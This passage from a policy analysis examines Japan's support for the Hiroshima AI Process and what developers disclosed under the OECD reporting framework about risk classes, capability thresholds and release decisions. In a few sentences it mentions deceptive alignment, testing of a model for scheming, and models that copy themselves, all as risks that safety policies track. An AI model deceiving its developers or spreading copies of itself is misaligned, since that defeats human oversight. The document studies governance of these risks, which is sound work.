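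That conclusion is based partly on the fact that Japanese strategy documents begin their chapters on AI risk with the country's "international contribution", but the order of topics is weak evidence of what a government cares about most. Ichikawa's observation about public opinion is stronger evidence. People in Japan have been less anxious than people in Western countries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match humans at most mental work, and in 2025 there was almost no discussion of strict rules that would apply before any harm occurred. This may be changing, as by October 2026 Communist members of parliament were urging the government to ask other countries to halt or ban development of the most advanced AI.

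Companies have been open about their own interest in a common format. Paula Goldman, who oversees the ethical use of technology at the American software company Salesforce, titled one section of her article "Fragmentation is the real threat" (Goldman, 2026, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*). She meant that countries' different definitions of risk and transparency create work for companies and hold back responsible use of AI. Goldman mentions the possible loss of meaningful human control, but as one of several problems that come with more complex AI products. Taira and Goldman both support the Hiroshima AI Process but disagree about the main danger.

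Large Japanese companies have similar reasons to favour common rules. In the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), Muneki Nemoto of NTT explains that the company based its AI policies on international frameworks and the regulations of the major countries where it operates. NTT treats risk management as an area for companies to cooperate in. Some of the staff whom Ema and colleagues interviewed hoped that linking the framework to national laws would reduce how many reports they had to write. Others wanted recognition from international bodies or influence over future regulation, so companies' motives are mixed too.

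MIC's summary of the Friends Group's action plan for 2026, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, lists a joint study of how the Reporting Framework fits with different countries' rules. The partners are a Singaporean government agency and Fayston Preparatory School from South Korea. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also presents the process as a way to bridge divides between national approaches. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* defends the domestic side of the policy and says that people sometimes misunderstand Japan's flexible approach as "hands-off".

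An interest in compatible rules explains why Japanese companies joined early and why the leaders at Hiroshima stressed interoperability before anyone had written the code. It doesn't explain why the code mentions biological weapons and models that copy themselves, since a common format for privacy and documentation would save companies just as much effort. The savings are also uncertain. The company in Osaka benefits only if regulators in Germany and Canada accept its Hiroshima report or at least ask for the same information, and otherwise it has one more form to complete.

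### Telling commitment from talk

A costly signal is an act that shows real commitment because someone without that commitment would not accept the burden it imposes. For example, two people selling used cars may both say that their car is reliable, but only one also offers to pay for any repairs over the next year. That offer is cheap if the car is sound and expensive if the engine is about to fail, so it is much stronger evidence of reliability than the seller's assurances.

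Expense alone does not make an action a costly signal. A government that wanted only prestige would still pay for an expensive international summit in Tokyo. Several years of support for the Hiroshima AI Process similarly show that Japan benefits from it, but not what the benefit is.

To show concern about frontier risk in particular, Japan would have to do something that a government interested only in prestige or trade would avoid. It could insist on questions about biological weapons even if American developers threatened to stop reporting. It could require developers to let the government test their most capable models, or publicly challenge a company whose report was misleading. Any of these might annoy the United States, drive companies away from the framework or slow the spread of AI in Japan.

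The absence of such acts would not prove that Japan is indifferent. Most leading frontier AI developers are American, and Japan has limited influence over them. It could regulate models sold in Japan, but companies might then release their best models elsewhere. A worried government in that position could reasonably decide that a voluntary code was the most it could get.

### Why all three can be true

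The motives are compatible because one policy can serve several purposes. In his message to Seoul, Kishida said that Japan's AI safety institute would work with other countries on "interoperable safety evaluation methodologies". Such tests could help find dangerous models and spare developers from repeating the same test in every country.

Fujii mixed motives even more openly in his October 2026 remarks. He offered three contributions from Japan: cooperation with the G7 and the OECD on assessing risks and sharing information, use of the Friends Group to spread the G7's values, and joint work with partner countries, including developing ones, on building trustworthy AI. The first fits concern about safety, while the other two mostly serve Japan's diplomacy and technology industry. When Takaichi spoke the following month about cyberattacks and loss of control, she also said that Japan wanted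 to host an AI summit soon and placed international cooperation within Japan's foreign policy for the Indo-Pacific.

Different groups in Japan may also sincerely support the process for different reasons. A diplomat might value the Friends Group's reach, an official at the AI safety institute better information about models, and a company like NTT a single reporting form.

These motives conflict only when Japan has to give something up. Tougher questions about frontier risk might make the reports more useful but reduce the number of companies willing to write them. A legal power to test models might make Japan safer but also less attractive to AI developers. Japan's choices in those cases are better evidence of its priorities than further speeches would be.

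### Four questions that separate the readings

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what the reports contain, what companies do, what Japan pays for and how it acts at home.

| Question | If concern about frontier risk is the main motive | If inexpensive diplomacy is the main motive | If compatible rules are the main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the reports reveal anything about frontier risk? | Japan pushes for specific questions about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and developers describe their tests and capability thresholds | General answers are good enough, and Japan cares more about the number of participants | Companies cover whatever regulators commonly ask about, and discuss frontier risk mainly where some country's rules require it |
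| Does reporting change what companies do? | Japan looks for better testing and safeguards, and objects if it finds none | Little changes, and Japan does not try to find out | Companies reorganise their records so that one set of documents works in several countries |
| Has Japan kept paying for the process? | Yes, even when the process gets little attention or irritates an ally | Yes, mainly for meetings and new members, until the cost rises or attention moves elsewhere | Yes, mainly for technical work that connects the framework to national rules |
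| Does Japan act on the same risks at home? | The government gets the powers and staff to test the most capable models, and accepts some burden on companies | It makes statements and sets up institutions with few powers | It passes a light law based on the international code and uses voluntary reports in place of new duties |

The reports are fairly indirect evidence about Japan, because the companies write them. If an American developer gives a vague answer about biological weapons, that does not show that the Japanese government was happy with it. It would be more informative to know what Japan asked for when the G7 and the OECD revised the questionnaire. Changes in companies' conduct are also indirect evidence, because a company might improve its tests after a new law or a frightening incident unrelated to the framework.

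Japan has more control over what it spends. Large, continuing spending would be evidence that the process is more than inexpensive diplomacy, but it would not show whether Japan was motivated by concern about frontier risk or by trade. Judging the motive would require knowing what the money bought. Spending on experts who can test models for dangerous abilities would suggest concern about risk, while spending on comparisons of different countries' paperwork would suggest an interest in compatible rules for trade.

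Domestic policy is probably the best test, because Japan can act there without G7 agreement and the costs fall on an industry it wants to expand. The timing of any action also matters. In June 2026 the government published a draft AI plan that highlighted cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind (Japan Herald, *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*). In July Takaichi promised to review the AI law so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026, *人工知能戦略本部*). If Japan took serious steps only after such models appeared, its concern could still be genuine, but it would be hard to argue that this concern was the reason Japan started the process in 2023.

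## What companies disclosed in the 2025 reports

Twenty-five organisations published reports in 2025 using version 1 of the Reporting Framework. They included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three leading developers of frontier AI. Those three already had public policies on their models' most dangerous abilities, and they mostly summarised those policies or referred readers to them. The Japanese companies wrote mainly about ordinary AI management, such as checklists, privacy and staff training, and some were unusually open about what they had not yet done.

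### Who reported

Published counts of the reports range from 17 to 25, mainly because organisations kept submitting them. The OECD's online list has 17 reports dated up to 18 April 2025, which matches CAIDP's count for 22 April. Fujitsu and Rakuten followed within days, and the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first reports, put the total at 19. (It lists 20 names, but Rakuten appears twice.) The Canadian company TELUS Digital added the 20th report on 28 May, and the OECD analysed those 20 in September. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA joined in October and November, so Bogen and colleagues had 24 reports for their January 2026 study. The Indian company Infosys brought the total to 25 on 29 December.

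The OECD writes on its page for version 2.0 that its 2025 paper analysed 25 reports, but the last five did not exist when the paper came out. Sources disagree about when the first reports went online. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives April 2025, while Bogen and colleagues give early May.

Nine of the 24 organisations in the Bogen study are Japanese and seven are American. Canada and Germany have two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea have one each. No organisation from three G7 countries, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, reported in the first round in 2025. Eighteen of the 24 organisations have at least 250 employees, but three have fewer than ten, and one report came from a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory. The number of reports can therefore rise without adding to what is known about frontier AI.

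All 13 companies that pledged at the launch to report did so, although Amazon did not report until 31 October. Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI were eligible as American developers of large models but did not report, even though Meta had advised on the questionnaire. Neither appears on the OECD's list up to November 2026. The French developer Mistral AI, which also advised on the questionnaire, is missing too. Because of these gaps and because Chinese developers are ineligible, nobody can use the framework to compare how all the main frontier developers handle dangerous capabilities. The companies that did report probably have better practices than developers as a whole, since a company with weak practices has less reason to volunteer.

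### The OECD's own analysis

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. They found that organisations developing highly capable models had set capability thresholds. The OECD's summary of the paper, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, adds that a few organisations were looking into security problems related to AGI.

Larger technology companies had more advanced ways of assessing risk and paid more attention to "systemic" risks, while smaller organisations concentrated on problems in their own sectors. But "systemic" is broader than "frontier". The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early analysis of the first 19 reports, gives bias across society and large-scale misuse as its examples of systemic risk.

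Most of the other findings concern ordinary governance. Companies that sell to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses informed customers through contracts. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few beyond the largest had adopted watermarks or similar technical marks. Disclosure about training data was inconsistent. Organisations worked with governments and universities more than with civil society groups.

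In its press release on the paper, the OECD (2025) described developers as "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The summary also reports that investment in AI safety "is growing" and that companies are more willing to share lessons from failures. One round of reports can't establish either trend, because there is no earlier round to compare it with. The OECD also had not verified the companies' descriptions. The findings are best read as a useful catalogue of what companies said they do, although counts would have been more informative than the summary's use of words such as "many" and "most".

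According to the same summary, some companies took part to show that they supported international norms, which the OECD calls a "diplomatic signal". Others were preparing for regulation or reassuring clients. Similar motives might explain Japan's own support, though the government's reasons may differ from the companies'.

Participants also strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalize honest companies and discourage others from reporting. The first point is fairly convincing, since a company that admits to lacking a safeguard would score lower than one that kept quiet. But Bogen and colleagues point out that if outsiders cannot compare reports well enough to tell good practice from average practice, a company with good practice gains little reputation by reporting.

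### Reports of 9 to 60 pages

The reports range from 9 pages, for the small German firm Data Privacy and AI, to 60, for Microsoft. The page counts that Bogen and colleagues list also differ between the two largest national groups. The nine Japanese reports have between 10 and 18 pages, with a median of 15. The seven American reports have a median of 28, but Anthropic's has only 10, and the OECD's questions take up much of that.

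Longer reports did not necessarily contain more information. TELUS Digital's report is 43 pages long, even though the company marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. About a third of the organisations answered some questions by referring to their earlier answers.

The reports also differ in what they describe. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined company-wide policies with details of particular models, and one focused on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. If one company writes that it tests "high-risk projects" and another that it tested a named model before release, a reader can't tell which company tests more, even if both statements are true.

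Bogen and colleagues found that the reports differed by type of company. Telecommunications operators and IT service firms described ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews that fit into their existing risk management, but said little about problems specific to AI, such as frontier risk. Some developers of foundation models relied heavily on their own published documents and were vague about how their policies work in practice. The companies with the most staff and public scrutiny could therefore give less detail in their reports than much smaller ones. Frank Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also noted the wide variation, which he attributed partly to the unstructured form. The one similarity he found was that companies cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

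### Seven answers to one question

The form's first question is how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". This question is a good test of the reports because a developer could use its answer to explain which dangers it would refuse to accept. All the reports have the same title, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The reports from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, NTT, SoftBank and Preferred Networks cover most of the range of answers.

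OpenAI first described its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. Under this policy, a model that reaches "High" capability must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks before release, and one that reaches "Critical" capability must have them before further development. OpenAI then described a second, more conventional system that sorts risks by type (compliance, security, reputation and operations) and scores them by likelihood and impact. Risks above its tolerance are "unacceptable" and require redesign, escalation or avoidance. Finally, OpenAI listed eight areas of concern, including privacy, bias, how well people can understand a system, and help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks.

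OpenAI gave a substantial answer, but did not explain in it what a model must be able to do to count as "High", or say whether any of its models had reached that level. It also did not explain how the two systems fit together, including whether a "Critical" model poses an "unacceptable" risk in the second system.

Microsoft gave the clearest account of frontier risk. It named three "tracked high-risk capabilities": giving significant help to someone who wants to build or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; giving similar help with highly disruptive cyberattacks; and doing expert-level work without supervision, including AI research. Microsoft may release a model it rates as low or medium risk if appropriate safeguards are in place, but a model rated high or critical needs further review and protection first. If Microsoft finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce,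 it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. It did not define "significant" help, and it decides for itself whether a risk has become manageable.

Microsoft also has separate categories for uses of AI. For example, staff must notify its Office of Responsible AI about any "sensitive use", which is one that could affect someone's physical safety, human rights or opportunities in life. This is ordinary governance that applies regardless of how capable the model is.

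Google described a general taxonomy of safety, privacy, security and transparency risks, followed by its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework has two sets of thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels. One covers misuse, and the other covers deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to follow its developers' wishes while pursuing other aims. Google did not state the levels in this answer. In the next answer, it explained that it runs "early warning" tests with an alert threshold to detect when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

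Anthropic answered only by referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website. The words "biological" and "chemical" do not appear in its report. The report mentions that Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and that new staff hear about it, but it does not describe the policy's contents, which include capability thresholds.

NTT classifies its uses of AI as unacceptable, high-risk or limited-risk, using a group-wide checklist. In a later answer, it explained that these definitions draw on the EU's AI Act and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the government's voluntary guidance. SoftBank uses four levels (prohibited, high, mid and low). It assigns them based on the AI Act's categories, whether a project falls in a sensitive Japanese sector such as finance, energy or healthcare, and the expected number of users and revenue. Executives review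 the high-risk cases. SoftBank wanted the categories to be easy for employees to apply, and it explained its criteria more concretely than several larger companies did.

Neither system considers a model's capabilities. If SoftBank were testing a new model internally and found it was very good at breaking into computer networks, the project might well get a low rating because it had few users, no revenue and no link to a sensitive sector. The criteria would work well for a bank's customer service chatbot, which is closer to the kind of project SoftBank seems to have had in mind.

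Preferred Networks answered in one sentence that it defines risks according to established guidelines, naming QA4AI, a set of guidelines on the quality of AI products, and the government's AI Guidelines for Business. Hitachi, which reported in November, began its answer with its principles for the ethical use of AI.

The table compares the seven answers to this question alone.

| Company | Pages in full report | How the company sorts risks | Does it mention weapons or cyberattacks? | Does it state when it would hold back? |
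|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 | Three dangerous capabilities, plus categories of use | Yes | Yes, it pauses if it cannot reduce a risk enough |
| OpenAI | 30 | Capability levels, plus general business risks | Yes | Yes, until safeguards are sufficient |
| Google | 28 | General taxonomy, plus capability thresholds | No, only "misuse" | No |
| SoftBank | 15 | Four levels, by legal category, sector, users and revenue | No | Only for prohibited uses |
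| Preferred Networks | 13 | By outside guidelines | No | No |
| NTT | 12 | Three levels, by type of use | No | Only for prohibited uses |
| Anthropic | 10 | Reference to its website | No | No |

None of the seven companies used the word "unreasonable" in its answer. The OECD's question mentioned unreasonable risks only as an example, so a company could answer in full by describing how it classifies risks.

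Developers disclosed less when asked how test results lead to action, although this was their best opportunity to explain their thresholds. OpenAI wrote that its evaluations inform "deployment gating decisions", meaning decisions about whether to release a model. Google wrote that it tests its models rigorously "at every layer of the stack", and did not mention its Critical Capability Levels. NTT gave the example of hallucinations, or false statements by language models, and said it deals with them partly by warning users. SoftBank wrote that it asks a model a fixed set of hostile questions and uses the weak answers to decide on further training. Earlier in its report, SoftBank had also stated a real stopping rule, that it does not release services that fail its quality standards, but it did not list those standards.

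### Plans, practices and numbers

Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out, according to Bogen and colleagues. For example, when the OECD asked Preferred Networks how it tests its systems, the company replied that it was "considering implementing" red-teaming for its language model products. Three questions later, it wrote that an outside organisation will conduct the red-teaming. In its answers on intellectual property and on incidents, it wrote that it carries out such tests "as necessary". All of these could be true if it had red-teamed some products and not others. But a customer who read only the answer on incidents would get a much better impression than one who read the answer on testing.

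NTT was easier to follow because it usually said when a measure was only planned. It intended to set up help desks for reports of malfunctions, monitor its systems' inputs and outputs, and share incidents within the group. It had not yet published a transparency report. But readers can't always tell which systems NTT was describing. In one answer it wrote that its systems use existing foundation models, which it does not train further. In others it referred to language models that it provides and to its research on small Japanese-language models.

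The reports also contained few figures that would show whether a practice works, such as error rates or test scores. The numbers companies did give tended to measure effort or popularity. OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined GPT-4o before release. Microsoft reported that other developers had copied its free testing tool more than 200 times. Google mentioned an initial $10 million for a fund that supports independent safety research. These figures don't show how often a model gave dangerous help or how much a safeguard reduced the problem.

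Microsoft cautioned that scientifically valid ways of evaluating generative AI are still at an early stage and that many common benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings. That is a fair reason not to treat a test score as proof of safety, but a developer could still publish the score with the warning.

The answers about incidents were also hard to interpret. SoftBank said it had had no incidents so far, and Preferred Networks said it had had none involving advanced AI. Version 1 did not define "incident", so a company that counted only serious failures could answer "none" in good faith after dozens of minor ones.

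### Do links avoid duplication?

Anthropic relied on references to other material more than any other company. In 33 of its 39 answers, it did little more than refer readers to other pages, nearly all of them its own. Its direct answers were mostly about staff training, the company's legal status, sharing information with other developers, and telling users that they are dealing with an AI.

It is reasonable for companies to link to existing pages. Large developers answer many questionnaires, and Microsoft wrote in its report that the ones it knew had a great deal in common. A company that maintains one set of pages and links to them saves work and avoids publishing contradictory versions. The pages may also be far more detailed than a form allows. OpenAI linked to 12 system cards, which describe the abilities and test results of individual models, and pasting them all into its report would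 not have helped readers. It would also be unfair to conclude from Anthropic's ten-page report that the company is more secretive than one that wrote 30 pages.

The defence is much weaker when a link replaces the answer. Web pages change, as Bogen and colleagues point out. Anthropic's report is dated April 2025, but someone who follows its directions a year later will find whatever the Transparency Hub contains by then. A researcher tracking what Anthropic changed between two annual reports would have no fixed starting point. It is also unclear whether a company's confirmation that its answers are accurate still applies to a page it has since rewritten. Links to dated versions would solve much of this. OpenAI provided one for its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, but it also linked to policy pages that it can rewrite at any time.

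References can also fit the question badly. Anthropic answered six different questions, including how it tests its models and what it does about the results, by referring readers to the same section of its hub, "Internal and External Risk Assessments". The section may well cover all six, but readers have to guess which sentences are meant to answer which question, and then do the same with another company's website before comparing the two.

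A direct answer would not have taken much work either. Microsoft explained its three high-risk capabilities and its commitment to pause in a few short paragraphs and referred readers to the full policy. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the form, even if they have to copy and paste from existing documents. Avoiding duplication is a good reason to link to long technical documents, but not to leave out a short summary.

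### What was new in the reports

Most of what these reports contained on frontier risk was already public. OpenAI took its levels from its Preparedness Framework, Google from its Frontier Safety Framework and Microsoft from its Frontier Governance Framework, and each company named the policy in its answer. OpenAI also identified some of its outside testers, including the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo. METR had tested how well OpenAI's o1 model could work on its own and do AI research, and Apollo had tested it for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. Naming the testers is useful because they could object if OpenAI described their work wrongly, but OpenAI had already reported their findings in the o1 system card.

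The reports made these policies easier to find and compare. A reader can learn in a few minutes that Microsoft tracks whether a model can do AI research, and that Google tests for "self-proliferation", a model's ability to spread copies of itself. Both subjects are closely related to a severe risk that the OECD had dropped from the questionnaire. A specialist who had already read the policies would have learned very little from the reports.

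NTT had also published its three-level classification of risks before its 2025 report, on its website the previous June (NTT Group, 2024). Its examples there were public criticism for inappropriate use of AI and fines for breaking the law, which are mainly dangers to NTT itself.

The details most likely to be new were about everyday practice. OpenAI wrote that it has a dedicated team for insider threats and an independent security audit at least once a year. Google wrote that some of the outside groups testing its Gemini 1.5 model had worked full-time and others one or two days a week. These details may have appeared elsewhere, but neither company gave a source.

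The Japanese companies also reported what they do not do, which is harder to find on corporate websites. NTT, SoftBank and Preferred Networks all stated that they had no reward scheme for people who report risks or flaws. NTT added that it does not publish information about its training data. Preferred Networks was more open about training data, pointing to papers on how it had built its PLaMo model, but said it does not disclose test results unless a contract requires it. Few companies would volunteer that they lack a safeguard, but a direct question makes this awkward to hide. This is probably the best argument for a common questionnaire, though it has little to do with frontier risk.

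NTT and Preferred Networks did not mention weapons or self-copying models anywhere in their reports, and SoftBank did not mention them in its answers on risk and testing. NTT mentioned cyberattacks, but mostly as something to defend against. Some of these omissions may have an innocent explanation, because a company that builds services on another developer's model has little control over whether that model could help someone make a pathogen. NTT described much of its work this way. The explanation fits Preferred Networks less well, because it trains its own models.

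NTT and SoftBank relied on the EU's AI Act and on Japanese guidelines, which fits an interest in compatible rules better than a concern about frontier risk. But the reporting form no longer included a question about weapons, so only developers that already had a policy on them had much reason to mention the subject.

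## What changed in the 2026 questionnaire and reports

On 28 May 2026 the OECD replaced version 1 of the questionnaire with version 2.0, and biological weapons and cyberattacks returned to the form. Companies now have to explain how they decide that a severe risk is unreasonable, and they can tick a box to show that they have set capability thresholds. But the OECD also redesigned the form to attract small firms and companies that only use AI, most of which have no frontier model to describe. By 19 November, 35 organisations had reported on the new form, more of them French than Japanese. Several companies that had promised a report, including Amazon and Mistral AI, had not published one.

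### A form for users as well as developers

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in Paris during France's G7 presidency, at an event that the group Tech7 organised alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. Organisations from seven countries had tested the new form, and individual experts had advised on it. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft worked on version 2.0 through an informal OECD-led task force, so, as in 2024, at least one company that would later answer the questions helped to write them.

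The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has each organisation start by choosing one or more roles. A model developer designs and trains models, an application developer builds a product or service around a model, and a deployer puts the finished system to use. If a hospital offers patients a chatbot for booking appointments, the hospital is the deployer, the software firm that sold it the chatbot is the application developer, and the model developer might be OpenAI. Stating the role should help readers, who often could not tell in 2025 whether a company had built or bought the models it described.

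The OECD marks each question with the roles it is meant for. It recommends 30 of the 31 numbered questions to model developers and 22 to deployers, who can skip the ones on training data, copyright and secure test environments, among others.

Most questions now have tick-boxes followed by space for a description. For example, a company that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws ticks the kinds of reward it offers, then gives details or a link. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that readers can now see how many organisations report a practice as well as how they carry it out. This addresses a weakness of version 1, because Bogen and colleagues' Brookings study found the 2025 reports hard to compare.

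Some of the checkbox options are very broad, which will limit what the counts can show. In the question on research and investment, one option is just "Safety", which a company could tick whether it had 200 safety researchers or one part-time engineer.

Some other boxes are closer to legal arguments than to safeguards for copyright holders. Under the measures for lawful use of training data, a company can tick that its training "comprises a non-consumptive use of any underlying data" and that it cleans or tokenizes data as part of a "transformative" process. Both terms come from American disputes over fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and AI companies rely on them when copyright holders sue.

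It is also debatable how much simpler the form has become. Version 1 had 39 questions and version 2.0 has 31, but those 31 come with more than 40 lettered follow-ups, most of which need a written answer. Small firms, however, can leave stages of a system's life blank if those don't apply to them, and on some security questions they can describe their general approach and skip the boxes. The OECD has also added an optional request for the staff time and money an organisation spends on compliance. If enough companies answer it, there will at last be some evidence of how burdensome this kind of work is.

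The OECD said in its press release that the revisions extend the framework "beyond large model developers" to the many firms that build on or use their models. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said that sharing practices would help firms of all sizes adopt AI. This aim is mainly economic, and it fits an interest in compatible rules much better than concern about frontier risk. For example, a small recruitment company may have excellent privacy practices to report but nothing to contribute on frontier risks such as engineered pathogens.

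### Severe risks return to the form

Version 2.0 contains the most direct questions about frontier risk since the pilot draft of 2024. Question 1 is still about how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, but it now has a list of options. One option is to "define enhanced safety measures for specific dangerous capability thresholds". The OECD's examples of such capabilities are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and dangerous levels of autonomy. The examples still don't include models that copy themselves, which the G7 named in the code, although these might count as dangerously autonomous.

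Under Question 1A, organisations must now explain how they define "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". In version 1, the word "unreasonable" appeared only as an example, which companies could ignore.

The OECD lets an organisation without formal thresholds describe its policies, decision criteria or governance processes instead. The most revealing details are also optional. A company "may" give examples of situations in which its own models could pose an intolerable risk, and explain how its safeguards increase as a model becomes more capable.

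This flexibility makes sense for most organisations the OECD wants to attract. RATP, which runs the Paris metro and reported in 2026, has no reason to set a level of virology capability at which it would stop training a model. The OECD suggests in a footnote that thresholds can also be based on the severity of a harm, including its scale and reversibility, and a transport operator could give a sensible answer in those terms.

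Leaving thresholds optional makes much less sense for a frontier developer. It could write that a safety committee reviews severe risks before each release and has the authority to delay it. That answer is acceptable under the instructions, but it would not tell a reader which capabilities would lead the committee to delay a release. Since every organisation now states its role, the OECD could easily have required thresholds from model developers and left them optional for everyone else.

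Even a company that answers in full may describe a threshold that outsiders can't check. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. It wants OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders, and to commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses one. For example, a company could replace the threshold that a model "significantly helps" a novice make a pathogen with the threshold that twice as many novices complete a set of laboratory tasks with the model's help as without it. The quantitative threshold is far easier to verify, but it is useful only if the tasks resemble what a real attacker would have to do, and there is no agreement yet on which tasks those are.

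The table compares how the two versions deal with the subjects closest to frontier risk.

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 | What a developer can still leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable risk | An example within a general question | A compulsory question of its own (1A) | Any formal threshold, if it describes a process instead |
| Dangerous capabilities | No mention of weapons or offensive cyber abilities | Named as examples beside a tick-box (1) | Which of them it tests for, and what it found |
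| Testing by AI safety institutes | No specific question | Yes or no (2) | Which institute, which model and what result |
| Decisions to release a model | A general question on how tests inform action | Who decides, on what evidence and with whose approval (2A) | What result would stop a release |
| AI agents | No specific question | Whether it has them, and how it controls them (14) | How well the controls work |

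The published record contains little evidence of who wanted these additions, which matters for judging Japan's motives. In its launch announcement, the OECD credits the pilot and the individual experts and mentions no request from any government. The footnote to question 1A refers to the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 and to two general risk management standards, but not to the list of seven risks in the Hiroshima code. Two other additions, on testing in less common languages and on publishing statistics about how people use AI, come from commitments made in New Delhi. The OECD seems to have been updating the questionnaire to reflect commitments that companies had already made elsewhere. Japan may well have supported that, but nothing public shows that it led the effort.

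### Testing and the decision to release

Question 2 covers how an organisation finds weaknesses, misuse and new risks before and after release. It has more than 15 options, from internal red-teaming to monitoring how several AI agents affect one another. An organisation that uses independent red-teaming answers a further question: "Are any national AI safety / security institutes of the AISI network involved?" The network links public testing bodies in several countries, including Japan.

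The question is a useful addition because companies could skip the subject in 2025 without anyone noticing. Now a frontier developer that has given the institutes no access has to say so publicly. Falsely answering "yes" would be risky, since the institutes would know and could object. But a company could truthfully answer "yes" even if one institute had only examined one model for an afternoon two years ago. The OECD does not ask how much access the institute had, what it found, or whether the company changed anything as a result.

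Question 2A is probably the best question on the new form. It is compulsory and covers how an organisation decides to put a model or system into use: who has the authority, what evidence they need, who must approve, and which safeguards must be in place first. Version 1 had only a vaguer question about how test results "inform actions".

A frank answer could reveal important facts. For example, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end. A reader who knows only that the group exists might assume that it can stop a dangerous release. If OpenAI explains who advises and who decides, as question 2A and a later question on governance both invite it to do, the reader can see that the leaders have the final say.

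Question 2A has a gap because it covers only deployment. Developers often use a new model internally for weeks or months before they sell it, for instance to write code or run experiments. The institute also wants OpenAI to evaluate the risks of this internal use. The OECD does not make clear whether internal use counts as deployment, so a company could describe a strict process for releases and say nothing about the period before them.

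### Pledges and reports

The day after the launch, the OECD published a list of roughly 55 organisations that had pledged to report on the new form. By the end of November, only about 20 had done so. In the first round, all 13 companies that pledged in February 2025 eventually reported, 12 of them within three months. The lower rate this time was perhaps to be expected, because many of those pledging for the first time are small French companies with fewer staff to spare than Google or NTT. They can still submit a report at any time.

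The OECD has also extended the deadline for organisations to submit reports for its next analysis. At the launch it asked for them by 1 September 2026, and by 23 November it had moved the date to 15 January 2027. It did not give a reason, but the extra time should produce a larger and more varied set of reports.

The organisations submitted the first 31 reports between June and September, and the OECD published them on 2 October. Four more followed between 2 and 19 November. The table shows the number of reports by country, based on the OECD's online list.

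| Country | 2025 | 2 October 2026 | November 2026 | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
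| Total | 25 | 31 | 4 | 35 |

No French organisation reported in 2025, when the framework opened in Paris, but ten did in 2026, the year of France's G7 presidency. They include RATP, the consultancy Artefact, the legal research company Jus Mundi and the freelance marketplace Malt. None of the ten is a leading developer of frontier AI. Holding the presidency evidently helps a country to recruit companies, but it is not yet clear whether the French ones will report again under another country's presidency. No organisation from Italy or the United Kingdom has reported in either round.

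Japan's total fell from nine reports to eight. Six of the eight came from companies that had also reported in 2025: Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten. The newcomers are Ubie, a health technology company, and Cognisant LLC. Across both rounds, 11 Japanese and 10 French organisations have taken part. The University of Tokyo's claim that Japan has the most participants in the world is therefore still narrowly true overall, but not for the 2026 round alone.

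Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again by November. That is a fairly good rate for a voluntary exercise, and comparing one year with the next depends on these repeat reports. The table below covers the companies of most interest here.

| Company | Reported in 2025 | On the pledge list of May 2026 | Reported by 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
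| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| NTT | Yes | No | Yes |
| SoftBank | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preferred Networks | Yes | Yes | No |

Google was probably one of the companies that reported again. One of the six American entries dated 2 October is unnamed on the OECD's list, as is one American entry from April 2025. The OECD has confirmed elsewhere that Google reported in the April 2025 round, although no entry carries its name, so the simplest explanation is that both unnamed entries are Google's. Meta and xAI did not pledge to report.

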